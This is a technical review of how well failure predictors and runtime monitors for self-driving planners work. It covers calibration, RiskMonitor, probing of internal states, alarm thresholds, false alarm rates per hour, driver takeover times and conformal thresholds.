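A policy trained on human driving assigns high probability to what a human would probably do next, which is not always the best plan. In *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined three vision-language planners that choose the most probable option at each step. At 82 recorded moments, the car was stationary and human raters most liked the plan to pull away. The planners kept the car stopped in 41% to 84% of these cases.

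Bao and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about when to start. In a hypothetical example, a planner assigns a 30% probability to pulling away in each half-second. The car always takes the more probable option, which is waiting, so it stays put for the full five seconds, even though the planner gives a wait that long a probability of only about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

The team then sampled 16 more plans from each planner and trained a small separate network to choose among them. The network uses each plan's speeds, accelerations, headings, probability and similarity to the other plans, along with the car's recent motion, but no camera images. Its choices were about 15% closer to the human driver's path, on average, than the planners' usual plans. On a second collection of recordings, choosing the most probable sampled plan brought little or no benefit, so the planners' own probabilities did not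 identify the better plans they had produced.

The improvement came with more false starts. With the smallest planner, failures to start fell from 84% to 17%, but false starts rose from 5% to 32% of the 22 moments when the car should have stayed stopped. Pulling out too early may be far more dangerous than waiting too long. The network also learns only to rank plans within one scene, so in its current form it cannot detect when all of them are bad.

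### Confidence in answers and explanations

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty separates right from wrong answers to questions about traffic. Five models answered questions from French driving theory tests and questions about nuScenes scenes. The uncertainty score combines the spread of the model's answer probabilities with a measure of how much the image contributed to the answer. On clear images, AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.57 on the theory questions and from 0.52 to 0.67 on the nuScenes questions. NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, scored 0.57 on the theory questions and 0.52 on the nuScenes questions.

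They also measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The usual measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence. If group b contains n_b of the N answers, the calibration error is:

E = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

A model can do well on this measure and still be useless for raising alarms. If it is right half the time and always 50% confident, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for mistakes and correct answers. DriveFusionQA, a model built for driving questions, came close to this pattern, with the lowest calibration error on the theory questions (13.5 percentage points) but an AUROC of 0.49.

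The clearest sign of overconfidence came from the general-purpose model Qwen3.5. Adding glare to the nuScenes images lowered the model's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident in every group of predictions, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% on clear images to 93% with glare.

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which general vision-language models rate their confidence from 0 to 10, separately for what they saw and how they reasoned. Changing parts of the written reasoning left Qwen3-VL-8B's ratings of what it saw nearly the same in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, the share was 70% to 79%. A rating that barely responds to the reasoning behind an answer is unlikely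 to reveal a mistake in that reasoning.

A direct test would be to have a driving model rate a planned path and then check how the drive went, but neither experiment included this. According to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), the released version of Alpamayo 1.5 does not provide a score for ranking its own paths.

Alpamayo writes a short explanation before each path, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, used these explanations to check the paths. They inspected 150 simulated examples and judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, 43 of them because they included claims that the camera images did not support. Of the 75 explanations that involved lane-keeping, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 that involved lane changes.

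Of the 100 examples with a reliable explanation, 26 had a path that did not match it. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. If a mismatch were used as an alarm for unsafe paths, it would have a recall of 78%, a precision of 27% and a false positive rate of 21%. This is a useful signal, but people had already removed the unreliable explanations, and a car would have to do that by itself. The team's best automatic method for detecting mismatches compares the path with the lane it follows. Its F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on which language model judged the match.

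### Loss prediction and RiskMonitor

Training a neural network requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong each output is. Engineers can calculate it because the training data contain the right answer y. On the road there is no right answer to compare with, so loss prediction trains a second network, g, to estimate the loss from the first network's internal features h:

L = loss(ŷ, y) and L̂ = g(h)

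Here ŷ is the first network's output, and training brings the estimate L̂ close to the true loss L. The trained g can then estimate the error of a new output without using y.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used this idea to build RiskMonitor. Training an end-to-end planner can involve hundreds of losses, so they chose the one that penalizes plans for coming too close to other road users. In their setup, this loss is positive if another road user comes within 1 metre of the car on its planned path. RiskMonitor predicts only whether the loss is positive, because the loss's size reflects overlap and ignores speed, which matters more for the severity of a crash. They freeze the planner's weights while training RiskMonitor.

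The basic version, RiskMonitor-T, takes as input the planner's tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent either the car's own plan or one other road user, just before the planner turns them into paths. An attention mechanism weights the road users by their relevance to the plan. RiskMonitor-G also receives the distances between the planned path and each road user's predicted path at every future step. It gives each road user a separate risk score and adds the highest score to the result, because a collision with any one of them counts as a failure.

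Safe plans greatly outnumber unsafe ones on real roads. Xiong and colleagues therefore divided the safe examples into four parts, trained a separate network on each part plus all the unsafe examples, and averaged the four networks' scores.

They tested four planners on nuScenes and one of them, UniAD, also in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that builds dangerous situations from real recordings. The table gives precision at 50% recall. The simple rule in the comparison applies the 1-metre test directly to the planner's own predictions of where others will go.

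| Planner and test | Share of moments with a collision label | Simple rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, nuScenes | 8.1% | 57.9% | 33.5% | 63.1% |
| VAD, nuScenes | 7.7% | 27.7% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| GenAD, nuScenes | 7.6% | 66.0% | 41.7% | 59.3% |
| SparseDrive, nuScenes | 7.4% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 54.3% |
| UniAD, NeuroNCAP | 50.4% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 95.0% |

RiskMonitor-G has a precision of 63.1% for UniAD on nuScenes and 95.0% in the NeuroNCAP simulator. These figures imply similar false positive rates, about 2.6% and 2.7%. Nearly the whole difference in precision comes from the share of dangerous moments in each test, so the higher figure does not mean that RiskMonitor-G works better in the simulator.

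The simple rule does well at this threshold, although its leads over RiskMonitor-G with GenAD and SparseDrive are not statistically significant. But it scores above zero only when a predicted path overlaps the plan, which happens in 45% to 61% of the labelled collisions. At 70% recall, its precision drops to 11% to 19%, compared with 37% to 43% for RiskMonitor-G. Over all thresholds on nuScenes, RiskMonitor-G had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91, RiskMonitor-T 0.82 to 0.88, and the rule 0.72 to 0.79. Dropout uncertainty reached 0.64 with UniAD.

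RiskMonitor also shows that a monitor's performance depends partly on the planner's perception. Between 11% and 21% of the labelled collisions on nuScenes involved something the planner had not detected. RiskMonitor-T still ranked most of these as riskier than normal driving, so the tokens apparently contain some signs of danger from undetected objects. At a false positive rate of 10%, however, it caught a smaller share of them than of the other collisions, most clearly with UniAD. In one simulated crash, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, and RiskMonitor-T raised no alarm.

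### Braking when RiskMonitor raises an alarm

Xiong and colleagues then connected the alarm to the brakes. They ran UniAD 50 times in each of 20 NeuroNCAP scenarios. At the first score above the threshold, the car began braking at up to 6 m/s² and continued until the end of the run. They set each threshold on separate scenes, and each monitor drove only in scenes that it had not seen in training. The collision rates were:

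| Scenario | UniAD alone | With the simple rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Approach from the front | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Approach from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The fall from 63.9% to 23.7% is large, even though UniAD was already adjusting its plans to avoid predicted collisions before the monitor was added. The simple rule achieves much of the improvement, except when another vehicle approaches fast from the front. In that case, RiskMonitor-T prevented the most crashes, which suggests that the tokens contained a warning missing from the predicted paths. RiskMonitor-G, which adds distances to the same tokens, did somewhat worse, so the distances can also reduce performance.

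All the scenarios are dangerous, so the test barely penalizes unnecessary braking. A car that braked at the start of every run would probably avoid many of these crashes too. Xiong and colleagues present the braking as a proof of concept, not as a system ready for real roads. On nuScenes, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected only 34% to 54% of the collision episodes.

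### What internal states add to the outputs

A predictor that reads internal states can score well without needing them, if the same information is available from the outputs. Advani and colleagues tested this by training similar small networks on different inputs from VAD. One network received VAD's planning representation, a list of 512 numbers. Another received just 24 numbers that describe the car's motion, the route command and the planned path. A further network received both. The AUROC for each type of failure was:

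| Failure | Internal states | State and outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan more than 2 m from the human's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan more than 1 m to the side | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |

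Adding the internal states never produced a statistically significant improvement. The small drops in the last column don't show that the extra information is harmful, because a network with 512 more inputs can easily overfit.

The comparison may favour the outputs. The first three failures are defined by the distance or angle between the planned path and the human's, so a predictor that receives the planned path already has one of the two paths needed to calculate the label. The last two failures avoid this problem because their labels depend on the road boundary and the positions of other road users, neither of which the state-and-output predictor receives. It still predicted boundary failures better than the internal-state predictor did, and clearance failures about equally well.

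A weaker baseline could have reversed the conclusion. For a combined failure label (a plan more than 2 metres off or a new collision), the internal states scored 0.844. They would have looked valuable against a baseline of the car's motion and the route command (0.753) or of the planned path and the route command (0.815), but motion, command and path together scored 0.900.

Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. Predictors of large mapping errors reached an AUROC of 0.780 using the network's internal states, 0.825 using its finished map, and 0.811 using both.

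These results do not prove that the internal states contain no useful information beyond the outputs. VAD derives its path from the planning representation, so that representation must contain much of the information in the path in some form, and a small network may be bad at extracting it. Advani and colleagues also trained a network on the internal states to correct the output-based predictor's errors. This again brought no clear gain, but a larger network might succeed.

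### The turning confound

The high scores for heading errors are misleading. A predictor given only the route command scored 0.795, because recognizing a turn is enough to rank most of these failures above most safe moments.

Suppose a car records 800 moments of straight driving, 5% of which are failures, and 200 moments of turning, half of which are failures. A predictor that outputs 1 during turns and 0 otherwise has an AUROC of 0.80. It gives every moment within the turns the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

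Advani and colleagues observed much the same on strongly curved paths, where even the predictors that used internal states were near chance for heading errors. Sideways errors were easier to predict, but the best AUROC for them still fell to about 0.70, and more than half of the plans were over a metre off.

The same confound may affect any predictor whose developers report one score for all kinds of driving. The BMW predictor's apparent ability to recognize difficult junctions is probably an example. Reporting AUROC separately for straight roads, gentle bends and sharp turns would reveal the problem with little extra work.

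### Comparing the audit with RiskMonitor

Both papers found a strong signal in the explicit outputs, although their results on internal tokens look opposed. Xiong and colleagues read a planner's internal tokens successfully, while Advani and colleagues found no clear benefit in doing so. RiskMonitor-T's average precision, a summary over all recall levels, did not differ significantly from that of the simple rule on any of the four planners. Most of RiskMonitor-G's advantage over RiskMonitor-T came from the predicted paths, which are also outputs.

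RiskMonitor-G beat the simple rule, but this does not show that the tokens are necessary. The rule has no trained parts, and in the team's ablation, every trained version that uses the geometry also uses the tokens. A trained monitor that uses only the geometry might do just as well.

The audit's output-based predictor received VAD's planned path but not VAD's predictions for other road users, so it had no direct information about where they were. That probably explains its weak score of 0.703 for clearance. RiskMonitor-G, which received those predictions, reached 0.907 on the same planner and recordings with a similar 1-metre label.

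The difference also appears with internal states. Advani and colleagues gave another network the tokens of 32 road users, and it reached 0.697 for clearance. RiskMonitor-T, which also reads road users' tokens, reached 0.851. The labels differ, with one team counting 12.8% of moments as failures and the other 7.7%, and Advani and colleagues' labels may be harder to predict. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that their networks missed some of the useful information in the internal states.

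The evidence therefore favours starting with the planner's outputs, provided they include its predictions for other road users. A developer who also wants to read internal states should show that adding them improves this stronger predictor on the same drives, which neither paper tests. RiskMonitor-G needs the predictions for other road users, so it is not fully black-box and would not work if a supplier released only the planned path.

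### How early the danger appears inside a policy

An internal monitor cannot warn of a danger before the policy has represented it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when policies represent dangers, using policies that receive the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. One policy learned by imitating human drivers, and another by trial and error in simulation. The study also covers SMART, a model that predicts the movements of many vehicles at once.

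They used linear probes, very simple classifiers trained on a policy's internal states. Each probe predicts which square of an 8 × 8 grid another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. If w is the probability that the probe gives a square shortly before a collision and a is its average for that square over the whole drive, the change in the signal is:

(w − a) / a

An early warning would appear as a high value near the car several seconds before impact. In the imitation policy, the signal was weak and scattered four, three and two seconds before the collision. It concentrated around the car only in the last second, which the team judged too late to avoid the crash. The policy trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, although it crashed so rarely that the data are sparse.

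More training data helped the policies ignore distant vehicles. But the internal signal was strong for nearby vehicles whether they were approaching or moving away.

Jeon and colleagues also changed the internal states to see whether the plan would follow. They moved the representation g of another vehicle in the direction w_s that the probe associates with a chosen future position:

g′ = g + (α / |S|) × Σ w_s

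The sum runs over the set S of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. In some cases the change put the other vehicle's predicted path in the car's way, and in others it corrected a wrong prediction. A second probe read the policy's plan, which changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. Only 34 of these 181 cases corrected a mistake, and the team measured the plan inside the network rather than a new drive. Still, the results suggest that the policies often use their predictions when they plan, so a late or wrong prediction can cause a bad plan.

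The signal appears late partly because of selection. A policy that represents a threat early will often avoid it, so the remaining collisions are mostly ones it did not represent early, and these give an internal monitor the least information. The probes may also miss signals that a more complex network could find, and a gradual approach within one 12.5-metre grid square would not show up. A separate predictor that tracks the other vehicle directly could detect the danger before the policy represents it.

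## Lead time, false alarms and misses

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more safe driving. The right threshold depends on how often failures happen and how much time a person or a brake needs to respond.

### Moving the threshold

Cheng and colleagues tested FusionMonitor at two thresholds, one aimed at a false positive rate of 5% and the other at 1%. They also tried two alarm rules. Under the first, a single frame above the threshold is enough, while the second requires three in a row. Their precision and recall by drive imply these counts:

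| Target rate and rule | Motorway collisions caught (of 25) | Safe motorway drives with an alarm (of 50) | Junction collisions caught (of 99) | Safe junction drives with an alarm (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one frame | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| 5%, three frames | 25 | 39 | 91 | 18 |
| 1%, one frame | 21 | 30 | 64 | 4 |
| 1%, three frames | 16 | 19 | 55 | 2 |

With the one-frame rule at the junction, the higher threshold cut the number of safe drives with an alarm from 26 to 4 but raised the number of missed collisions from 1 to 35. It helped less on the motorway because the scores of safe and dangerous moments overlap more. Even the strictest setting there raised an alarm in 19 of the 50 safe drives and missed 9 collisions.

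At 20 frames per second, requiring the score to stay above the threshold for three frames delays an alarm by only a tenth of a second. But it causes more misses, because a score that rises above the threshold for one or two frames no longer triggers an alarm. At the junction, with the 5% target, the three-frame rule removed the false alarms from eight safe drives but missed seven collisions that would otherwise have been detected.

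Kuhn's three-second moving average makes a larger sacrifice of time. If the raw score jumps from s₀ to s₁ and stays there, an average over W seconds reaches the threshold θ after:

delay = W × (θ − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

With W = 3 and Kuhn's threshold of 0.45, a jump in the score from 0.2 to 0.9 takes 1.1 seconds to raise an alarm. A jump from 0.2 to 0.6 takes 1.9 seconds, so the filter delays the least certain warnings most. If the score returned to 0.2 after one second at 0.9, the average would peak at 0.43 and would not raise an alarm. This would avoid a false alarm if a pothole caused the jump, but it would miss a real hazard if the cause was a child stepping into the road.

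### One failure an hour

On equal numbers of failures and uneventful sequences, Kuhn's motion-only predictor had a recall of 80.0% and an implied false positive rate of 23.6%. Suppose a car drives itself for an hour with one disengagement. The hour contains 360 ten-second windows, of which one ends in the disengagement and 359 do not:

correct alarms = 0.80 × 1 = 0.8

false alarms = 0.236 × 359 ≈ 85

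The car would raise a false alarm every 42 seconds on average, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would precede a disengagement. The predictor's accuracy over the hour would still be 76%. A predictor that never raised an alarm would reach 99.7%, so accuracy is a poor measure when failures are rare.

This calculation classifies each window once, although Kuhn's predictor updates its score ten times a second. It derives the false positive rate from the overall accuracy of 78.2%, and assumes that this accuracy also holds at the lowered threshold of 0.45 and that Kuhn's randomly drawn sequences resemble an ordinary hour of driving. Real alarms would also cluster, so half a minute at a difficult junction might produce one long alarm instead of three.

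The assumed failure rate matters most. Zhou and colleagues cite one disengagement per 47,000 km. At 40 km/h, a car would take 1,175 hours to drive that far, and at the same error rate it would raise about 100,000 false alarms.

The general formula uses the recall r, the false positive rate f and the share of windows that precede a failure, π:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Half of the alarms would be correct in an hour with one failure only if the false positive rate, f, fell to about 0.22%, roughly a hundredth of its present value, without any loss of recall. Even Kuhn's best version, which has a false positive rate of just under 15% when predicting seven seconds ahead, would raise up to 54 false alarms in that hour.

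### Checking a 5% false positive rate

A threshold that gives a 5% rate on validation drives can give a different rate on test drives. Cheng and colleagues' results tables do not list the test rate, but readers can calculate it from the other numbers.

The motorway test contains 1,242 dangerous frames and 31,304 safe ones. A recall of 48.9% means about 607 correct alarm frames. A precision of 21.7% means that these were 21.7% of all alarm frames, so there were about 2,799 in total and 2,192 of them were false:

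f = 2,192 / 31,304 ≈ 7.0%

The same calculation for the 1% target gives 1.9%. At the junction, the rates come out at 4.8% and 0.7%, slightly below their targets.

The difference probably arose because the motorway validation set contained only 25 drives. These supplied 10,330 frames, but frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a few unusually calm drives could have lowered the threshold. The comparison with the other methods still holds, because they missed the target too. Reconstruction error had a false positive rate of 7.3% on the motorway and 8.7% at the junction, and time-to-collision had a rate of 6.0% at the junction.

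FusionMonitor's precision was much higher at the junction, at 71.1%, in good part because dangerous frames made up 15.3% of the junction test but only 3.8% of the motorway test. If dangerous frames had been as rare at the junction as on the motorway, and nothing else had changed, precision there would have been about 35%.

### Scoring drives instead of moments

A weak predictor can still have high recall by drive. On the motorway, reconstruction error had a recall of 96% by drive but only 11.1% by moment. Its precision of 32.4% by drive implies that it also raised an alarm in all 50 safe drives.

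Long drives make this worse because each moment is another chance for an alarm. If a predictor raises alarms at random in a share f of moments, the probability of at least one alarm in n independent moments is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 5% and one moment per second, a 22-second drive has a 68% chance of containing an alarm, and a one-minute drive has a 95% chance. A random predictor could therefore reach 95% recall on one-minute drives.

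Drive length may also explain why reconstruction error did far worse than chance in the EvoEye tests, with an AUROC of 0.262, when Cheng and colleagues scored whole motorway drives. A simulated drive that ends in a crash is probably shorter than a safe one, so it has fewer chances to reach a high score.

The remedy is to count an alarm as correct only if it falls within a set period before the failure, and as false if it comes earlier. Scoring each moment separately does this automatically, but it can give low recall to a predictor that misses no crash. With a three-second horizon, a predictor that flags only the last second before every crash has a recall of 33%. A good evaluation should therefore report results both by moment and by failure.

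### When a long lead time is misleading

Lead times usually cover only the failures that a predictor caught, so missing the difficult ones can raise the average lead time. In an invented test with ten crashes, predictor A warns of four, at 5, 5, 6 and 6 seconds ahead, and misses the rest. Predictor B gives the same four warnings and also catches the other six, each 2 seconds ahead. B is clearly better, but its median lead time is 2 seconds and A's is 5.5. If each miss counts as a lead time of zero, A's median falls to zero and B's stays at 2 seconds.

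In the junction test, reconstruction error had a longer median lead time than FusionMonitor but missed 17 collisions, while FusionMonitor missed one. Counting each miss as a lead time of zero, as Liang, Lou and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

A very early alarm may also be luck. A predictor that raised alarms at random 85 times an hour would raise at least one in the ten seconds before 21% of crashes, with an average lead time of just over five seconds. If the evaluation accepted any alarm in the minute before a crash, the same predictor would be credited with predicting 76% of crashes, with an average lead time of 37 seconds.

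Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that very early warnings can come before the risk is evident, but they consider FusionMonitor's warnings timely. Its median lead time of 4.2 seconds on the motorway is harder to interpret than they suggest, because it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe drives. Some of the early alarms before collisions were probably false alarms too. Researchers could check by picking random moments in safe drives, treating them as crashes, and measuring lead time in the same way. The real lead times would be evidence of prediction only to the extent that they were longer than these.

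### How much warning a driver needs

Takeover time runs from the vehicle's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on the subject, cites a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used the same data but excluded the only mean above 8.7 seconds as an outlier.

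Each of those values is a group average, so it doesn't show how long the slowest people took. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured individual drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that their 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the situation was not urgent.

Takeovers on real roads can be much faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 cases from four manufacturers. The average is probably this low because many of the drivers were already watching the road, so it is a poor guide to how fast a passenger reading a book would react. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment in their review, young drivers without a secondary task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense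 traffic.

A driver who has touched the brake is not yet safe. Liang, Calvert and van Lint therefore divide the time a vehicle should allow into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The compared studies recommended takeover budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total budget of 8.65 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Their situational awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

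*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows why the buffer is necessary. It examines 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

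Their data also point to a difficulty with training predictors on disengagement logs. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. If BMW's logs have a similar delay, some of the braking that helped Kuhn's motion-only predictor in the final moments may have been the driver's. Part of the measured lead time would then come after the driver had noticed the problem.

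Remote operators may need longer because they have to understand the scene from screens. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* cites an experiment in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video of a three-lane road to reproduce the positions of the traffic well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. In simulated driving, people took around 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task added an average of 5.3 seconds to the reaction times of people remotely driving a real vehicle.

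### How much warning the brakes need

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a stops after v/a seconds. The warning can be shorter than that, because the car covers only half as much ground while braking as it would at constant speed. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road and the response time is t_r, the minimum lead time is:

T = t_r + v / (2a)

The table is based on hard braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road and response times of 0.2 seconds for an automatic system, 2.72 seconds for an average driver, and 8.7 seconds for a slow one.

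| Speed | Stopping time once braking begins | Warning for automatic braking | Warning for an average driver | Warning for a slow driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.3 s | 1.4 s | 3.9 s | 9.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 4.6 s | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 11.0 s |
| 130 km/h | 6.0 s | 3.2 s | 5.7 s | 11.7 s |

These are minimums because they assume full braking from the first instant and allow no time for the driver to look for a better option. Gentler braking at 3 m/s² would add 1.2 seconds to each required warning time at 50 km/h and 3.0 seconds at 130 km/h. Steering around the obstacle may need less time, and an oncoming vehicle leaves the driver less time to react.

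Predictors with a horizon of two or three seconds are mainly suitable for triggering automatic braking. The seven seconds of warning from Kuhn's predictor would be enough for an average driver to take over, but not for a slow one. None of the main predictors has been shown to warn reliably ten or more seconds ahead.

Some vehicles on the road give far less notice. In tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real vehicles requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. A driver who responded in 1.14 seconds, the fast on-road average, would take over only after the vehicle had left its lane.

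### How drivers respond to false alarms

Earlier warnings are not always better. If an alarm comes seven seconds before a failure, the driver may look up, see an ordinary road and think the alarm is false. Huang and Pitts (2022), cited in a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, warned that drivers may mistake early takeover requests for false alarms, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. Liang, Calvert and van Lint also conclude that takeovers get worse when the time budget is unnecessarily long.

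This evidence about false alarms is limited because it concerns requests that come too early for a real event. It does not establish how many needless alarms a driver will tolerate before responding more slowly. However, the example of an hour with one failure suggests that the effect could be strong. A driver who ignored every alarm from the motion-only predictor would be right more than 99% of the time, and would quickly learn to ignore them.

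The harm a false alarm can do depends on how the car responds to it. A false alarm that makes the car slow down slightly is a nuisance, while one that triggers hard braking on a motorway could cause a crash. Engineers could use a low threshold for the mild response and a much higher one for the severe response, with a separate false alarm rate for each.

### What an evaluation should report

False positive rates are hard to compare because each prediction covers a different length of time in different studies. Kuhn's rate of 23.6% for ten-second windows is equivalent to about 85 false alarms an hour. SelfOracle's rate in normal simulated driving is only a fifth as large, at 4.6%, but its windows last roughly three seconds, so it is equivalent to about 55 false alarms an hour. For a predictor that runs at 20 frames per second, a 5% rate means 3,600 false alarm frames an hour. A driver could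 experience these as one three-minute alarm or as hundreds of short ones, which are very different disturbances.

Researchers should therefore report false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, measured on drives that played no part in choosing the threshold, and state how they merge neighbouring alarm frames. The EvoEye motorway test does not provide such a rate, because its traffic was designed to be dangerous. The whole test lasts about half an hour and 42 of its safe drives had an alarm, which amounts to at least 80 false alarms an hour.

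Studies should report recall at fixed lead times, such as two, five and ten seconds before a failure, and count every failure in the denominator. A reader could then see, for example, that a predictor catches 80% of failures two seconds ahead but only 30% five seconds ahead, and decide whether it suits automatic braking or a human takeover. For recall at five seconds, an alarm that stops more than five seconds before the failure should count only if the vehicle has already acted on it.

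Studies should report the failure rate of their test data alongside these figures, so that readers can use the precision formula to estimate the predictor's precision where failures are rarer. They should also report the number of independent drives, because a thousand frames from one crash record only one failure.

The main published results fall well short of this:

| Predictor and year | Test data | Period before the failure | Recall | False alarms | Lead time |
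|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues (2017) | Tesla road recordings, half from around disengagements | 5 s before to 1 s after | about 90% | about 10% of windows | not reported |
| Michelmore and colleagues, dropout (2018) | Udacity simulator | 3 s | 73% | 28% of moments | fixed at 3 s |
| SelfOracle (2020) | Udacity, changing weather and light | more than 4 s | 77.0% | 11.9% of windows | fixed at more than 4 s |
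| Kuhn, motion only (2022) | BMW road recordings, half before disengagements | 0–7 s | 80.0% | about 24% of moments | not reported |
| Kuhn, all inputs (2022) | BMW road recordings, half before disengagements | 7 s | over 86% | under 15% of moments | fixed at 7 s |
| ThirdEye, change score (2022) | Udacity, unusual conditions and faulty networks | 1–3 s | 99% | precision 44% | fixed at 1–3 s |
| Grewal and colleagues, ensemble of 5 (2024) | Udacity, unusual conditions and faulty networks | 1–3 s | 94% | precision 78% | fixed at 1–3 s |
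| Sharifi and colleagues, 95th percentile (2024) | Udacity, four kinds of weather | up to 3 s | 91.8% | precision 71.4% | not reported |
| RiskMonitor-G (2025) | nuScenes road recordings, four planners | length of the planned path | 34–54% of episodes | 30 an hour | not reported |
| Cheng and colleagues, motorway (2026) | Apollo in CARLA | up to 3 s | 48.9% of moments | about 7% of moments | median 4.2 s |
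| Cheng and colleagues, junction (2026) | Apollo in CARLA | up to 3 s | 64.8% of moments | about 4.8% of moments | median 2.8 s |
| Liang, Lou and colleagues, UniAD (2026) | Bench2Drive routes in CARLA | up to 2 s | 72.5% of failures | 5% of moments | mean 1.12 s, misses as zero |

The methods in this table cannot be ranked by recall because their tests differed. Fridman and colleagues included the second after each disengagement, so their result is not comparable with either of Kuhn's. The five Udacity rows come from the same simulator, but SelfOracle had to raise its alarm more than four seconds before a failure, while ThirdEye and the ensemble could raise theirs one second before. Precision depends on how common failures were in each test and cannot be converted into false alarms per hour without that information. RiskMonitor-G has the lowest recall but the most useful false alarm figure,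 and its "failures" are recorded moments when a planned path came too close to another road user, rather than crashes.

The most reliable comparisons are between methods that one team tested on the same drives, such as FusionMonitor and time-to-collision. Even the two FusionMonitor rows differ in how common and how predictable the collisions were. No one has published both recall at several fixed lead times and false alarms per hour of ordinary road driving for any predictor in the table.

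## Alarm thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Stocco and colleagues, with SelfOracle, and Cheng and colleagues, with FusionMonitor, set their thresholds to limit false alarms and then measured how many failures they missed. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead lets a developer first choose the largest acceptable share of missed failures, then use recorded failures to find the threshold.

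### Ranking a new failure among the old ones

Suppose a developer has n recorded failures and takes one risk score from each, such as the highest score between five and two seconds before the crash. The developer sorts these scores and puts the threshold at the k-th lowest. If ε is the acceptable miss rate, then:

k = ε(n + 1), rounded down

The vehicle raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold. If a new failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the probability of missing it is at most ε.

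The proof needs only a ranking argument. Put the new failure's score together with the n old ones. Nothing distinguishes the new failure from the others, so its score is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1, from lowest to highest. The vehicle misses the failure only if its score is below the k-th lowest old score, which puts it in one of the lowest k places. Therefore:

P(miss) = k / (n + 1) ≤ ε

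Ties can only reduce this probability, because a score equal to the threshold still raises an alarm. The guarantee holds for any predictor and any distribution of scores, provided the old and new failures are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

With 99 failures and an ε of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.31. The vehicle misses a new failure only if that failure's score ranks among the lowest five of the 100 scores, which has a probability of 5%.

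### How few failures are enough

The rule works only if k is at least 1, which requires at least 1/ε − 1 failures. The last column of the table uses the average of 47,000 km per disengagement that Zhou and colleagues cite.

| Acceptable miss rate | Failures needed | Driving needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.4 million km |
| 5% | 19 | 0.9 million km |
| 1% | 99 | 4.7 million km |
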